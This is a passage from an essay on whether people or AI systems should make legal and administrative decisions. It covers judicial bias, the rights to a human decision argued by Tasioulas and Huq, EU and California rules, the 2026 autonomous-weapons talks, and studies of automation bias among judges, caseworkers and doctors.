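If the effect in the war-crimes case was real, the judges may have let a defendant's nationality and manner sway them when they should have been reading the law, or they may have supplied equity that the rule lacked. Jason Willick, a *Washington Post* columnist, wrote in a piece that the University of Chicago Law School excerpted that the effect showed either the judges' fallibility or "their superior wisdom", and that these might be the same thing.

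Posner and Saran lean towards the view more favourable to human judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *Cyber-U*, quote them as writing that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. Posner and Saran also argue that because GPT-4o decided as students do, it must be a worse judge than professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

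Posner and Saran would need an independent reason to think that the judges' decisions were better than the students', and the experiment does not provide one. Professors grade students on whether they apply precedent, so students have a reason to be careful about it that a judge with life tenure lacks. The students could be worse than judges at most of the job and still be right about this appeal. The studies of clinical prediction also found that experience does not reliably improve judgment.

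It is more useful to ask whether the judge would openly state whatever moved her as a reason, and whether she would apply it to the next defendant who shares it.

A caseworker at the invented welfare agency who keeps paying the woman in intensive care can easily pass the test. She records in the file that the claimant missed her assessments because she was in hospital, and she treats the next claimant in hospital the same way. If she keeps paying a man because he was polite and reminded her of her father, she will probably leave that reason out of the file, and it will not apply to the next claimant.

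Some influences on judges are plainly unjustifiable. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. No judge would give that as a reason in an opinion. Even without a theory of equity, we can say a machine that ignores football results is better in that respect.

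The war-crimes case is less clear because the researchers changed the defendant's nationality, biography and attitude together. A judge could hardly defend nationality as a reason. She might defend attitude in sentencing, where courts openly consider remorse, but it is difficult to see how remorse bears on whether a conviction was legally sound. Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' written reasons left out the defendant's characteristics and discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy.

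The judges failed that standard, at least as a group, but they were not necessarily all hiding something. A judge may not know that the defendant influenced her decision, and one who does know may expect a higher court to reverse it if she admits this. Since each judge decided only one version of the case, nobody can tell which would have ruled differently for the other defendant.

Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge and co-author of the *Cyber-U* article, describes a more open way to handle a law that a judge dislikes. If the law compels a bad result, she will follow the law, but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result and urging the higher court to reconsider. She adds that bankruptcy judges have limited power to "do equity". Either way, the parties can find out what she thought, and another court can respond to it.

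A reason can be bad even if a judge states it openly and applies it consistently. A judge in a segregated state could once have openly given a defendant's race as a reason and applied it to every defendant of that race. Stating a reason openly does let other people see it and challenge it. They cannot challenge a judge's private sympathy in this way, even when it leads to the right result.

### Codified and equitable justice

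Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman name the two ideals behind this dispute in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). Codified justice puts standardisation first, so the same facts lead to the same result whoever decides. Equitable justice allows discretion in the particular case and rethinking of the principle while applying it. Courts have always mixed the two. Re and Solow-Niederman expect automation to change the mixture, because machines are good at codified justice and efficient, data-based justice is very attractive to the people who pay for courts.

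They worry partly about what people will come to value. An agency can measure whether it treated identical files identically much more easily than whether it was merciful when it should have been. If it reports its consistency every quarter, it may gradually stop asking about mercy.

They also fear that the law will stop changing. A judge may try to be consistent throughout her career, but she learns things and eventually retires, and her successor sees some questions differently. A system trained on past rulings keeps deciding as the judges of that period did. This difference is real, but the system's owner can also change the law by retraining the system. The owner chooses when that happens, and the people in court might not notice.

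In the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, Kieffaber (2025) argues instead that predictability favours an automated judge. People can plan their lives around a rule if they know how a court will apply it. A defender of codified justice can add that the legislature should change an unjust rule for everybody, and that a judge who quietly softens it for one sympathetic defendant takes away the pressure for that change while leaving less sympathetic defendants subject to the rule.

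I think the disagreement is mostly about who should correct a bad rule, and when. A legislature can correct it for everyone after a delay, while an official can correct it today for the person in front of her. The woman in intensive care needs her money this month, so legislative reform comes too late for her. But the agency could help her now and still fix the rule for everyone if caseworkers had to record each exception and somebody used the records to amend the rule. Many exceptions first made as a matter of equity would then become part of the code.

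### When reasonable judges disagree

A rule sometimes supports two answers, and in those cases following the law does not settle the decision. In a study based on the Thai bar exam, the human examiners split between two coherent readings, while most of the language models adopted the same one. This made the models more consistent than the examiners, but only because one reasonable view had nearly disappeared.

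Suppose 100 claimants at the agency have cases like this. Six of its ten caseworkers read the rule against the claimant and four read it in her favour, so about 40 of the 100 keep their payments. A model that always takes the majority reading stops payments to all 100. The caseworkers' system is obviously unjust, because whether a claimant can pay her rent depends on which caseworker gets her file. The model removes that injustice by making the 40 worse off, and its consistency doesn't show that the six caseworkers were right.

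A different model might have reached the opposite decision. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that GPT-5 advised breaking a contract 100 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Each was highly consistent, but they gave opposite advice on whether a promise binds a party who would profit by breaking it. Rizner suggests that parties who expect an AI system to help decide their disputes could name a "model of record" in advance. That might work between two companies with lawyers, but a welfare claimant lacks the bargaining power to negotiate which model is used.

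Researchers can also build the majority view into their measure of accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' sentences with the judges' average, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. All the models were closer to that average than the judges were. The study treats this as evidence that the models are closer to any plausible correct answer, but that does not follow. Suppose five judges propose two, three, four, five and six years. Their average is four, and they are 1.2 years away from it on average. A model that proposes five years is one year away, so it counts as more accurate. But if the right sentence was two years, as one judge thought, the model is off by three years and the judges by an average of two.

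Consistent decisions may still reflect the prejudices that people worry about in human deciders. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They varied less than human jurors and convicted less readily, but they showed the same psychological biases.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of cases that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ...". He does not expect AI to displace judges, though he thinks judges will increasingly use it behind the scenes. He thinks it may gain ground first in private arbitration, where it promises much cheaper decisions.

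Posner's other remarks suggest a reason to have a person settle close calls even if her decisions are no better or fairer than a model's. Judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to one another and to political and social pressure, so an argument about a judge's ruling can change what later judges do. People can argue about a model's ruling too, but that changes nothing unless whoever controls the model decides to act on the argument. This reason is weaker in an office that doesn't publish its decisions, because outsiders then have nothing to argue about.

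### Choices that nobody sees

Many judges will probably consult a model and then decide for themselves. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". The answer did not determine the outcome, and he disclosed what he had done. Critics such as Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object that consulting a model hides the judge's choices. She has to choose which model to ask, how to word the question and whether to ask again if she dislikes the answer. She may then present the result in her written opinion as something she found out, even though her choices did much to produce it.

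*Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) also warns of opaque procedure and uncritical reliance, and argues that screen design affects how judges use a model's output. A panelist quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* points to the "random and arbitrary" choices people make even earlier, when they build the models. The problem is probably greatest in constitutional cases. Coan and Surden (2025) discuss the distinctive features of these cases, including an old text that is hard to amend and full of broad generalities. Such general wording leaves a lot for the judge to decide, and a model's fluent answer can obscure this.

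But judges hide their choices without software too. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant influenced the judges' decisions and precedent had no detectable effect, yet their opinions discussed precedent and did not mention the defendant. Posner calls the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they reach them the "paradox of the official story". Models learn from these justifications, so they can reproduce the reasoning without learning what influenced the judges. Posner adds that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision either.

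One advantage of a model is that researchers can rerun a case on it, whereas a judge can't forget a case and decide it afresh. Posner and Saran could change the defendant and see whether GPT-4o's answer changed. But rerunning a case requires the same model, wording and documents, and a judge who consults a chatbot privately may not keep any of them.

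## Choosing which decisions a person must make

Posner would keep a person for the close cases, but often nobody knows which cases are close until someone has looked at them. An office that wants to automate therefore has to choose in advance which kinds of decision a person must make. Five questions can help, and each answer also indicates what the person's role would be.

### Five questions about a decision

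Software can decide a case when a clear rule settles it. If a tax return was due on 31 January and arrived on 3 February, it was late, and software can compare the two dates as well as a person can. It is harder to say whether a claimant's back pain rules out "regular work", because someone has to decide what counts as regular. A caseworker should work through that kind of file herself, with the software's estimate available, because if she only approves a finished answer, the choice stays with whoever built the software.

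An appeal is good enough when it can restore what someone lost through a mistake. For example, a tax office can refund a fine with interest. When the loss can't be restored, such as a year spent in prison, a person has to judge the case before the decision takes effect.

One way to choose which decisions a person must make is by whether they grant something or take it away. Wrongly paying a claimant costs each taxpayer a tiny amount, while wrongly ending her payments may cause her to lose her flat. An agency could therefore let software approve claims on its own and send only refusals and terminations to a person.

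Susienka's argument about owning a decision is strongest where the decider owes a duty of care to the person affected. In those cases, it matters which person decides. A contractor in another city who checks scans may catch mistakes, but the patient's own doctor still has to decide on the treatment and explain it to her.

One reason to have a person make a decision is that the rule itself may need challenging. The people who wrote the invented agency's rule about missed assessments were not thinking of patients in intensive care. A rule deserves suspicion if it is new, if no court has examined it, or if the people it affects have little say in changing it. The official who applies such a rule needs the power to refuse and somewhere to report the refusal.

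For four different decisions, the answers look roughly like this:

| Decision | Clear rule? | Mistake reversible? | Takes something away? | Duty of care? | Rule may need challenging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a late tax return | Yes, unless there is an excuse | Yes | Yes | No personal duty | Sometimes |
| Ending a disability payment | In part | Only the money | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| Prison sentence | Usually only a range | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
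| Strike on a person | No | No | Yes | Very limited | Yes |

Software can issue a penalty for filing taxes late, provided that a person hears excuses afterwards. A person should decide whether to penalize someone for tax fraud, because that depends on what the taxpayer knew. Michigan's unemployment agency went wrong partly because it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, without establishing what the claimant knew.

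Back pay can replace the money a disabled claimant loses when benefits are wrongly terminated, but not a flat lost in the meantime, so a person should approve each termination before it takes effect. If each of the agency's 10,000 recommendations took half an hour to check, the work would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time caseworkers. If they caught half of the 600 mistakes and made no new ones, each correction would take nearly 17 hours of staff time, which seems reasonable to protect somebody's income. If they caught only 20, each correction would take 250 hours, and the agency might do better to spend their salaries on improving the software.

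For a prison sentence, all five answers favour having a person decide. For the strike, the answers are more mixed. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and no formula settles what is disproportionate. The target also cannot appeal once he is dead. Both facts favour having a person decide, but a soldier hardly owes an enemy the care that a doctor owes a patient. The case for keeping a person can therefore be very strong even without such a duty of care.

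### When the answers conflict

An office deciding which decisions a person must make should consider whether it can undo the harm from a delay, as well as the harm from a mistake. A fully automatic defibrillator, for example, reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and delivers a shock without anyone pressing a button. Nobody can undo the result if the device gets it wrong, but requiring a doctor's approval would kill people by delaying the shock.

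The distinction between taking a benefit away and granting one can also mislead. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came out only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor lost nothing she already had, but a refusal can still harm someone who needs somewhere to live. Scarcity blurs the distinction further. If a city has 50 flats and 400 applicants, software that is allowed only to grant flats still determines which 350 applicants go without.

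A clear rule can also be a bad one. Software could apply a mandatory ten-year sentence without error, but no judge would have to look at a defendant for whom ten years is absurd. When nobody can undo the result, doubt about a rule should probably count for more than its clarity in deciding whether a person must apply it, because a later reform would come too late for people who had already served their sentences.

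Sorting decisions more carefully does not settle what to do if the people making them worsen the results. A court in that position would still have a reason to keep its judges and a reason not to.

### Tasioulas's case for a right

So far the office has chosen which decisions a person must make. A right to a human decision would let the person affected insist on one, whatever the office preferred. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas thinks there is a moral case for such a right. It might require institutions to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human afterwards. It might also forbid automating some decisions altogether, even for people who would be happy with a machine. He suggests killing, imprisonment, hiring, firing and university admission as candidates, though he claims no special authority over the list. He thinks traffic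 lights are probably too trivial to qualify.

These duties suit different decisions. An appeal would usually be enough for a tax penalty, and a disability claimant might want to opt out. Neither helps the target of a military strike, who probably doesn't know that anyone is deciding about him. If he has a right to a human decision, it has to take the form of a ban on automating the decision.

Tasioulas's reasons concern how a decision is reached, so they would still apply if machines reached results as good as a judge's. He wants a litigant to be able to understand why she lost and to see that the law was the reason. He reports that a system called Lex Machina can predict the chances of success in American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers can, but it does so using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that decided cases on that basis might often reach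 the correct result, but it could not give the loser a legal reason for it. This seems a good objection to some machines but not all, because anyone could follow Burgess's count of favourable factors, and some software simply applies the legal rule.

His second reason, answerability, is harder for an engineer to meet. A human judge can commit herself to upholding the law and take responsibility for a particular sentence. The designers of an AI judge are responsible too, but only at a distance, and many people share that responsibility. He quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. (Dhami herself would choose the algorithm.)

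Tasioulas also values what he calls solidarity between judge and judged, who can both reason about the same law and are both vulnerable to misfortune. When a judge is lenient with a man because of his abusive childhood, her leniency can express the thought that she might have ended up on trial herself. Tasioulas thinks the same lenient sentence from a machine would mean something different, because a machine does not share that vulnerability.

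He thinks these considerations matter most in complex decisions that affect serious interests and on which reasonable people could differ. He adds that part of the right may be collective, a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for people, with some freedom to choose which ones. A collective right would address the worry that all 1,000 defendants might choose an AI judge and leave the human judges idle, but only by refusing some of those defendants the AI judge they chose.

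Tasioulas objects to the argument from consistency that several answers to a question may be equally reasonable, so some of what looks like noise may be legitimate disagreement. He also cites a finding from *Noise* that one American asylum judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. It is hard to believe that reasonable disagreement explains so large a gap. Even if it did, an applicant's life would depend on which judge she happened to get.

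Waiting times are a practical problem for the opt-out. Tasioulas puts the backlog of court cases at 30 million in India and 80 million in Brazil, and he takes this seriously as one argument for automation. Someone who can have a machine's answer today or a judge's in several years may have a right to a human decision but be unable to wait for one.

### Huq's doubts

Aziz Huq opposes a right to a human decision. He examines the main justifications for one and concludes that none of them supports a general right. Writers sometimes cite him as a supporter, perhaps because his article is titled "A Right to a Human Decision."

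Huq argues that a right to some human involvement would change little, because people already choose the data and the goal of practically every system now in use. To have any content, the right must be to human judgment after the machine has classified the individual. He then asks why the timing should matter so much.

Huq argues that accuracy does not explain the preference for human decisions, because machines usually make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to human choices, which had a far lower success rate. Huq regards it as a serious problem if a program's mistakes fall mainly on one race, but he points out that people can distribute mistakes just as unfairly and make more of them.

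Huq is also unpersuaded that taking part in a decision has enough value of its own to support the right. He looks at how much weight existing law gives to participation, because he treats legal practice as a rough guide to what people think an interest is worth. That is a weak test of a moral claim, since the law may be wrong. In a footnote, he concedes that he cannot fully answer someone who thinks the state's legitimacy depends on involving each citizen personally. Tasioulas's claims about answerability and solidarity are close to that view, so Huq's article leaves much of the case for the right unrefuted.

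Another complaint is that machines judge people by statistics. Huq imagines a laptop with a screensaver that is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different sort of evidence, because if the screen had been red she would have seen red. Evidence like hers can deter wrongdoing, since it depends on what a person did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. That reply seems too hasty, because a claimant who has followed every rule has her own reason to want a decision that depends on whether she did.

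Some writers defend the right to a human decision because it might check automation bias or the growing power of governments and large companies. Huq thinks frequent audits would counter the bias better, because individuals are an erratic safeguard, and he doubts that scattered individuals could use the right to shift much power. He is more sympathetic in the case of armed drones. If keeping a person involved meant fewer lethal strikes without seriously harming a war effort, he thinks it would be plausible to call doing so an obligation.

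Huq would still leave much of what courts do to people, because he considers machines unsuitable where data are scarce, where nobody can say exactly what the machine should predict, and where the question has an ethical component. The ethical limit is a judgment about technology, which he made in 2020 and expected to hold for the foreseeable future. If machines became good enough at ethical questions, Huq's reason for keeping a judge would no longer apply, but Tasioulas's still would.

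Huq and Tasioulas also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Huq considers the predictive parts of bail and sentencing proper work for machines. Tasioulas objects that a bail decision also involves the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependents, and that people who treat it as a forecast have changed the problem to fit the tool.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine could not rely on flawed training data and would have to meet the industry's usual performance standards. He leaves for later the question of when a program satisfies due process, privacy and equality. He adds that some people, such as welfare claimants used to officials looking down on them, might find a machine less humiliating. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position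 as a demand for better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

A well-made program can still be wrong about a particular person. A program is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose the agency's software gives each of 10,000 claimants a 94 percent chance of no longer qualifying, and 9,400 of them no longer do. The software is perfectly calibrated, but if the agency stops all 10,000 payments, 600 people wrongly lose their income. The woman in intensive care could be one of them, and proof that the software met industry standards would not help her. She needs a way to dispute the decision in her own case. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to do that, modelled on due process. A legislature could grant both this right and Huq's, since Huq's deals with the quality of the software and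 this one with its remaining mistakes.

### What the law asks of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions, is the best-known legal version of the right. Even where an exception applies, the person affected can normally demand human intervention. The rules are stricter for health data, so an agency that automated decisions based on medical files would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

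The article does not specify what the human has to do. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Huq notes that it is still unclear whether she must reconsider the merits or only check that the process ran properly. A reviewer who only checks the process could confirm that the software read the right file without asking whether the claimant was ill.

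The SCHUFA judgment made it harder to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. A contractor that scored claimants for the invented welfare agency could count as a decision-maker, as SCHUFA did, if caseworkers nearly always followed its scores. The court gave no figure for how often they would have to follow them.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reviews the purposes proposed for Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed at all of them. He argues that putting humans in the loop is no longer enough and that the law should foster human agency in other ways too.

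Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk systems include software for deciding who gets public benefits and software that helps judges apply the law. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

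Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies what a supervisor must be able to do, but it does not generally require her to approve each decision. A human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, can therefore meet the requirement. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

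California requires more of the person when a health insurer refuses care. Since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the recommendation of the patient's provider and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The restriction applies to refusals but not approvals, which is consistent with the question about taking and granting. A law that California's governor signed in September 2026 deals with employers who let AI alone decide to fire someone. How much such a rule protects a worker depends on what a manager has to check before confirming the dismissal.

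Requiring a human signature on a decision may add little human judgment. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada in which software would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling. A human referee who agreed would sign the ruling. One who disagreed would have to revise it, and the state's employment department would then investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Both the time pressure and the prospect of an investigation would encourage referees to sign.

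Neither EU law would apply to the strike on a person, because the AI Act exempts military systems and the data protection regulation does not cover national security. Rules for weapons have to come from international law.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. A News reports that a group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form. The conference did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

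The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said that the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

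RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* says that earlier, in September, the United States and Russia removed from a draft the requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons worry most about unpredictability. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, so it is hard to judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also warned of biased algorithms, weaker accountability, and armies coming to depend on these weapons before any law restrains them. The UN's human rights office fears that criminals and armed groups will get them.

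The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that Cordula Droege, the organisation's director for international law, wants absolute limits, above all on machines that target human beings. The organisation would also prohibit unpredictable systems. A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles could remain legal under such a treaty.

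Opponents of new binding rules answer that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. The United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among 50 states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of a binding law. Campaigners suspect that the leading developers mainly want to avoid restrictions.

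The existing rules cover what an attacker must take into account, but states disagree about whether a person must make this assessment for each attack. The opponents are right that using an autonomous weapon does not make an unlawful attack lawful. Without a more specific rule, though, a government could say that its software had weighed the likely harm to civilians, and it would be difficult to show that this was not enough.

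Better software might also weaken the argument from unpredictability. If a weapon chose wrong targets much less often than soldiers did, as in Danaher's hypothetical case, the Red Cross would have to base its objection to machines that target people on something other than error, such as Tasioulas's idea of answerability. An opponent could then ask why civilians should face a greater risk to preserve answerability.

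Most governments seem to want negotiations anyway. In October, 163 states backed a call for them in a UN General Assembly committee. They could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions ban.

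## How people review a machine's recommendation

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations reduces mistakes only if she reverses more wrong ones than right ones, whether the machine picks military targets or ends disability payments. Most reviewers reverse some of each. A caseworker who looks hard for errors in the invented welfare agency's recommendations will find some, but she will probably also mistake a few correct recommendations for errors.

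For a yes-or-no decision, call the machine's accuracy *a*, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects *s*, and the share of its correct answers that she spoils *f*. Accuracy after review is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s* − *af*.

Review therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*s* exceeds *af*, or equivalently if *s*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). The agency's software is right 94 percent of the time, so *s* has to be more than about 15.7 times *f*. A reviewer who catches half of the 600 mistakes still makes the agency less accurate if she reverses more than 300 of the 9,400 correct recommendations, or about 3.2 percent.

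This condition is harder to meet when the machine is more accurate. The ratio of *s* to *f* has to be 2.3 if the machine is right 70 percent of the time, and 99 if it is right 99 percent of the time. The hypothetical judge who overrode the machine 50 times caught a third of its errors and reversed only about 3 percent of its correct answers, but she still lowered the court's accuracy.

More simply, the condition is that more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. A reviewer who reversed 500 of the agency's 10,000 recommendations at random would fix about 30 mistakes and create about 470.

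All this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly ending a payment is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the agency can tolerate many more unnecessary overrides, because every override keeps a payment going. The condition becomes 9(1 − *a*)*s* > *af*, and *s* needs to be only about 1.7 times *f*. The reviewer who rescues 300 claimants could wrongly continue 2,700 other payments before she did more harm than good, even though the agency's accuracy would have fallen from 94 to 70 percent. An agency therefore has to decide how much each mistake matters before it can tell whether its reviewers help.

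### Weak and strong automation bias

A reviewer who approves everything has an *s* and an *f* of zero. Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to approve what the machine recommends. In a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

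*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a reviewer follows the machine without checking available evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which she has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A caseworker with the weak form never opens the hospital's letter about the woman in intensive care, while one with the strong form reads the letter, thinks the woman probably still qualifies, and stops her payments because the software is usually right.

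A 2017 experiment with 120 final-year medical students fits the weak form. The students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system, with or without automated advice. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice led students to take 65.8 percent more harmful actions and miss 33.3 percent more problems. One reason was that students with advice looked up less of the information that could have exposed the error.

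Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with a 2025 experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure didn't make these wrong replacements more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

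The two forms call for different kinds of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as negligence, since the reviewer could and should have looked. They count evidence as accessible only if someone trained for the job could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort. A reviewer whose workload makes checking impossible is therefore not showing automation bias. They apply this reasoning to reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only seconds approving targets proposed by a system called Lavender, and they regard such approvals as wrongful use or misuse of the software.

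Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a reviewer with strong automation bias is at fault for deference rather than carelessness, because she replaces reasons about the case with a reason about the machine. If the woman in intensive care asks why her payments stopped, the caseworker can say only that the evidence favoured continuing them but the software has a good record. The researchers think this is morally worse than the same mistake by a fully automatic system, because the caseworker was there to consider the claimant's own situation.

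An objector could say that the pathologists were sensible, since following software that has done well before may be rational for someone unsure of her own estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges a self-employed applicant creditworthy, then defers to a high-risk score although he knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular incomes.

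I find this convincing about the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the score. The pathologists are harder to blame. On average, each of them switched to the machine's answer two or three times, which is not enough to discover that switching is a bad bet. And a reviewer who knows that most of her overrides turn out to be wrong has a good reason to defer, at least as far as accuracy goes. (Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot check.)

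A 2024 experiment provides a clearer case of excessive trust. Participants used a stranger's record to judge how likely the stranger was to cooperate with them in a game. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did when advice labelled as from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as from an expert had no significant effect.

People also follow recommendations from machines they don't trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many doubted that tools such as COMPAS predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. This preference is not negligence or excessive trust, and more training in how the software works would not change it.

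### Bail judges with a recommendation

A policy change in Kentucky made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges already had a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, the policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with those at high risk, for whom the policy added no recommendation.

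Decisions not to require money bail rose by 50 percent for the low- and moderate-risk group. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

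As a check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge needs little help from software to see that such a person is low risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake. If she releases someone on her own initiative and he commits a robbery, people will blame her, but if she followed the recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The results fit that explanation, though judges might also have read the new policy as a sign of what the state wanted.

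The recommendations in Kentucky favoured release, but a recommendation to jail somebody or end a payment would presumably protect the decision-maker in the same way. A caseworker who wrongly overrides the agency's software has to explain herself, but if she approves a wrong recommendation, she does not bear the blame alone.

The best evidence on whether recommendations improve decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool that uses age and criminal history. The judge chose between releasing the arrested person on a signature and requiring cash bail, and the tool recommended one of these two options.

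The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 75.5 percent of cases when it was shown and about 70 percent when it was hidden. An office that counts only how often its reviewers agree with the software could therefore badly misjudge how much the software affects them. The welfare agency's reviewer who approves all 10,000 recommendations might not be paying attention, or (less plausibly) she might have reached the same conclusion every time from the files.

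Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The tool alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. When the two disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher, and it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well on release. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, although newer models might not.

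The trial's results are interim. A first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect, though there was some sign that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men at high risk. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, later analyses still find no significant effect on error rates, either overall or by gender or race.

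### Judges who override

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, and its judges often overrode them. The law there allowed bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, so the researchers could evaluate the overrides against a single aim.

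A judge may override the software because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which isn't a mistake about any particular defendant. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of her defendants, they estimated how many would have offended or missed court if she had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. As in the New York bail study, the researchers used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

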